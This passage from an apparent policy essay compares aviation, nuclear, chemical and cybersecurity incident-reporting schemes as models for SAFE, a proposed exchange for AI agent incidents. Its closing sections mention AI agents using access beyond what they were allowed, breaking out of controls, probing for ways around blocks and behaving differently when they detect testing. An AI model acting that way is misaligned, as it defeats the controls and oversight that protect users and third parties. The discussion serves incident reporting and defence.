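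ASRS protects individuals, while most reports to SAFE would come from companies. A separate FAA programme spares airlines a fine if they disclose a violation before the agency learns of it and then fix it. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft, but an FAA supervisor friendly to the airline let it keep flying them. Another inspector complained, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million. Protection for companies should require them to stop the dangerous activity at once, and someone other than their usual contact should check that they have.

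### Nuclear power: inspectors from other plants

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. They had realised that an accident at the worst plant could close all the others. *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 history of INPO by the political scientist Joseph Rees, takes its title from this idea.

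About every two years, an INPO team spends roughly two weeks at each plant. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who watch operators at work and compare what they see with good practice elsewhere. INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It does not publish the rating, but it shares the ratings with the industry's chief executives at an annual meeting, where those responsible for poorly rated plants have to face their peers.

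Embarrassment did not always make companies improve. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to close after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a damning letter to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives left. Other companies now had good reason to take INPO's private criticism seriously, because ignoring it could end with the NRC shutting down their plants.

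Insurance gives companies a financial reason as well. The plants' owners insure their property through a mutual company, which requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Federal law also makes every reactor's owner contribute to compensation after a very costly accident at any reactor, with a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor. Each owner therefore has a direct interest in how carefully the others work.

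American nuclear reactors produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and more than 90% in 2024, and emergency shutdowns became far rarer. How much INPO contributed is unknown because every plant joined, leaving no comparison group, and the NRC tightened its rules during the same years. Ownership also mattered. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) linked a 10% rise in output to the sale of plants into competitive markets and their concentration under fewer owners.

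INPO and the NRC can also miss the same problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Both organisations had overlooked signs of the leak for years.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and approve reactors faster. Supporters see this as overdue, since delay had made new plants very expensive. But if the NRC became less willing to close a badly run plant, plants would have less reason to act on INPO's criticism, even if INPO's inspections stayed as thorough.

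### Chemicals: a badge without a penalty

The chemical industry had a similar shock in December 1984, when a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988 the American industry's trade association adopted the Responsible Care programme, which required every member to commit to codes of practice on matters such as pollution, safety and emergency planning. Members assessed their own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled none of them for failing to meet the codes.

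In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions that more than 3,000 facilities reported to the government from 1987 to 1996, weighting chemicals by toxicity and adjusting for each plant's size and line of business. Members polluted more than comparable non-members to begin with, and they cut their pollution more slowly after joining.

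A scheme without sanctions might attract poor performers because outsiders often can't tell careful members from careless ones, so all members share the same reputation. Companies with bad records gain from this, while those with good records may lose. If the association never expels anyone, a company with a bad record gets the benefit without paying for any improvement. The theory of shared resources would predict this kind of free-riding, although companies may also have joined the association for reasons unrelated to Responsible Care.

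Lenox and Jennifer Nash tested the explanation in 2003 by comparing programmes in four industries. Responsible Care attracted more polluting companies, while a forestry programme whose association had expelled members for breaking the rules attracted less polluting ones. This result fits the explanation, but four programmes are too few to prove that the threat of expulsion made the difference.

In a later study of almost 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used statistical methods to separate the programme's effect from differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. They estimated that participation raised plants' pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16%. However, their second study estimated that participation prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Both estimates are reliable only if the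 methods fully corrected for the differences between companies.

The two findings make sense together because an explosion injures a company's own workers, destroys its equipment and frightens the public about the entire industry, whereas steady pollution mostly harms the people living nearby. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren had noticed the same difference between fires and smog in Los Angeles. If Responsible Care is a guide, a voluntary exchange for AI would do best on failures that hurt its own members, such as a corrupted tool that many of them use, and worse on small losses scattered among outsiders like the twelve hotels.

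As of 2026, the trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still requires its members to take part in Responsible Care. In the 2000s it began requiring outside auditors to certify members' management systems, so the early studies do not fairly describe the current programme.

Unlike members of the early Responsible Care programme, SAFE members would have to disclose their failures and preserve the evidence. Without legal protection, this requirement could deter the companies with the most to report. But if SAFE never checked whether members reported, careless companies could easily join for the good reputation. To avoid both problems, SAFE would have to make honest reporting safer and failing to report riskier than they are now.

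### Cybersecurity: sharing centres and a shrinking exchange

American companies have exchanged warnings about hackers through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) since the late 1990s, when President Clinton asked each vital industry to set one up. Banks founded theirs in 1999. A bank that receives a fraudulent email can report the sender's address and the attached file's fingerprint to the centre, which passes them on without naming the bank. A colour code shows how widely recipients may share each warning. Large banks pay higher membership dues than small ones.

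There is little public evidence on how many attacks these centres prevent. A successful warning leaves no incident to count, and careful companies are more likely to join, which makes members hard to compare with non-members. Research on commercial warning services suggests that pooling information is useful. Xander Bouwman and colleagues (2020) compared two leading companies that sell information about hackers. Even for 22 groups of attackers that both companies tracked, only 2.5–4% of their warning signs overlapped on average. Customers of one company therefore missed most of the signs the other had found, though some of those may have been wrong or out of date.

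The US government has tried to automate the exchange through its Automated Indicator Sharing programme, which the cyber-defence agency CISA has run since 2016. The programme passes warning signs between participants' computers within minutes. It is free, and a 2015 law protects companies from lawsuits for sharing this kind of information. Even so, the volume shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, according to the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security. Much of the fall occurred because one federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns. A later review found that the volume had recovered in 2024 but still depended on a small number of contributors.

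The legal protection lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress restored it in November, at first only until the end of January 2026. Before companies build sharing into contracts and software, they need to know that the protection will outlast the next budget dispute.

Funding is a recurring problem for organisations with the least money to defend themselves. The Multi-State ISAC serves state and local governments, including many towns with hardly any security staff. Its federal funding ended in September 2025, and it now relies on members' fees. *Sen. Schumer seeks DHS plan on AI cyber coordination* (CyberScoop, May 2026) reports that Senator Chuck Schumer cited the cuts as a reason to doubt that the government could help towns prepare for AI-assisted attacks. In September, the Center for Internet Security (2026), which runs the centre, announced a pilot with OpenAI to help local governments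 use AI for defence. Small towns may benefit a good deal from the pilot, but the centre would be in an awkward position if it had to warn them about one of OpenAI's own agents.

Well-funded industries can organise information sharing themselves. In May 2026 eight large communications companies, including Verizon and Comcast, founded a cybersecurity information-sharing centre for their sector, as announced in AT&T's *Eight Leading U.S. Communications Firms Form C2 ISAC to Strengthen Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026). Companies are easiest to organise when they know each other, face the same attackers and can afford to fund a centre. Most small AI deployers and hosts have none of these advantages.

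### One contract beneath the vulnerability catalogue

Security teams need a common identifier for each software flaw so they can tell whether two warnings concern the same one. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue has supplied these identifiers since 1999. More than 450 organisations in about 40 countries can assign them, and most are software companies that do so for flaws in their own products. The catalogue grew by about 40,000 entries in 2024.

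A single non-profit company, MITRE, ran the central catalogue for this apparently decentralised work under a contract with CISA. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the catalogue's board that the funding would run out the next day. The 450 organisations could still have found flaws, but they depended on MITRE's systems to obtain blocks of numbers and publish entries. If those systems had stopped, companies might soon have begun using incompatible names for flaws.

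CISA extended the contract that night for 11 months. Within a day, several board members announced a foundation that could run the catalogue with money from more than one source. The European Union opened its own vulnerability database the following month, and a group in Luxembourg started a system in which organisations issue numbers without asking a central body. CISA kept the original catalogue funded when the extension ended in March 2026, so the alternatives have not been tested as replacements.

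A related failure had already occurred in February 2024, when NIST, the American standards agency, fell badly behind in analysing the catalogue's entries. Many companies rely on NIST's separate database to learn how serious each numbered flaw is and which products it affects. The security company VulnCheck found that more than 90% of new entries over the next three months had received no analysis. New flaws still got numbers, but security teams had much less help deciding which to fix first.

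In July 2026 the White House launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to handle the growing number of software flaws that AI models find. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) quotes an official who said it aims to prevent companies from wasting effort on the same flaws. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, three federal departments and agencies manage it, participation is voluntary, and companies still have questions about liability and confidentiality. Gold Eagle publishes flaws through a Carnegie Mellon University platform that CISA already relied on, so it too depends on an older scheme. It collects flaws in software, which can be patched, but offers no place to report harmful actions by an AI agent, such as breaking into a hotel.

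### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Who reports | Protection | Sanction | Funder | Central dependency | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's ASRS | Pilots, controllers and other aviation workers | No FAA penalty for an inadvertent violation; identity removed | None from NASA; the FAA can use other evidence | Mainly the FAA | NASA and the FAA's promise | Roughly 2 million reports; effect on accidents unknown |
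| INPO | Every company that runs an American reactor | Ratings stay confidential | Peer pressure and higher premiums; closure by the NRC | Members | INPO, the mutual insurer and the NRC | Much better performance since 1980; INPO's share unknown |
| Responsible Care, to 2001 | Chemical companies, on themselves | None in law | None in practice | Members | The trade association | More pollution but fewer accidents |
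| ISACs | Companies or governments in one sector | The 2015 law, with a lapse in 2025 | Loss of membership | Members, sometimes government | The staff of each centre | Hardly measured |
| Automated Indicator Sharing | Federal agencies and companies | The same law | None | US government | CISA and a few large contributors | Volume fell 93% from 2020 to 2022, then recovered |
| CVE catalogue | People who find flaws, and software companies | None of its own | Loss of the right to assign numbers | US government | CISA's contract with MITRE | About 40,000 entries in 2024; effect on attacks unknown |
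| SAFE (proposed) | Developers, deployers, hosts, researchers and others | Confidential reports; no legal protection | Not settled | Not settled | The Linux Foundation | None yet |

The record is weakest on measured effects. Only Responsible Care has studies that compare members with similar non-members, and its results are the most disappointing. The other schemes might look worse if someone could study them as closely. ASRS and INPO have better reputations, and both are backed by a regulator that can revoke licences. SAFE has no such regulator, and its drafters chose to keep governments as observers.

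### When a failure has no patch

Some of these features would carry over to AI easily. Deployers can remove names from reports about agents, as pilots can from reports about flights. An exchange can also pass on a warning without revealing who sent it, as the banks' centre does, although a detailed record of an unusual agent may still identify its owner.

Repairs are harder because, as Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, when an agent uses access it should not have had, there may be nothing to patch and no flaw to assign an identifier to. Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent's blocked attempt to do something forbidden never makes the news. SAFE's proposed remedies mostly strengthen the controls that block such attempts. This is sensible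 because a blocked network connection stops an agent whatever its reasons were, but the next model may look for a way around those controls.

AI failures also cannot always be reproduced on demand, whereas an engineer who suspects a cracked part can examine it again. Suppose an agent breaks out once in 1,000 runs, and its developer wants to know whether a change has fixed the problem. Even if the change had no effect, 1,000 runs would pass without a breakout about 37% of the time. The developer would need about 3,000 clean runs to be 95% sure that the rate had fallen below one in 1,000. Anthropic found three intrusions in about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests. To be equally sure that it had reduced a rate that low, the company would need about 141,000 clean runs, and the model might behave differently if it detected that it was being tested.

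An exchange could reduce this work by pooling runs from many members, but only if the members used the same model version, instructions and tools. SAFE's list of evidence to preserve includes the model and safeguard versions, which would help investigators recreate the conditions. Investigators might still lack access to the model itself, as OpenAI's outside investigators did.

The model may also belong to a rival of whoever reports or reviews the incident. Suppose a bank's agent, built on one company's model and using another company's tool, enters a hospital's records. The bank has the logs, the first company has the model and the second has the tool. Each could gain by blaming the others, and a full record of the agent's work might reveal the bank's business methods to competitors. Nuclear companies could send inspectors into each other's plants partly because, in 1979, most sold electricity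 in separate regions, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. Tech.eu quotes Nvidia's Mark Weatherford as accepting that some members will ask whether sharing is best for their own company.

The exchange could avoid this problem by following NASA's example, employing its own analysts, who would have no model to sell, and giving members only the lessons. Accascina notes that SAFE's draft includes no public body comparable to NASA and proposes that international institutions help design its categories and distribute its findings, without seeing the confidential reports or having a veto. Accascina also draws a comparison with the organisation that manages internet addresses, which began under private leadership in 1998 and took almost 20 years to gain international legitimacy. Supporters of SAFE could fairly answer that a public body might have taken years to set up, while a group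 of companies produced a draft within about a week of forming their alliance.

Lessons also have to reach people who would never join a reporting scheme. NASA publishes its edited reports and a monthly newsletter for every pilot. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home needs the lessons too, but a detailed account of how an agent escaped could help an attacker repeat it. Accascina proposes publishing lessons by default, allowing narrow and temporary exceptions, and not letting the company involved decide alone what is safe to release.

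The sanctions are the hardest to carry over, because nobody licenses AI developers as the NRC licenses reactors. Insurers may be a partial substitute. If an insurer required a travel agency to report its agents' mistakes before covering the damage they caused, the agency would have a reason to read its logs, whether its model was open or closed. A hobbyist with no insurance would still lack that reason. Independent investigation may be easier to copy. In November 2026, House Republicans introduced a bill for a board that would investigate major cyber incidents, including those involving AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, nobody could face civil or criminal liability on the basis of its findings. An earlier federal board for cyber incidents lasted only from 2022 until January 2025, when the administration dismissed its members during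 an investigation.
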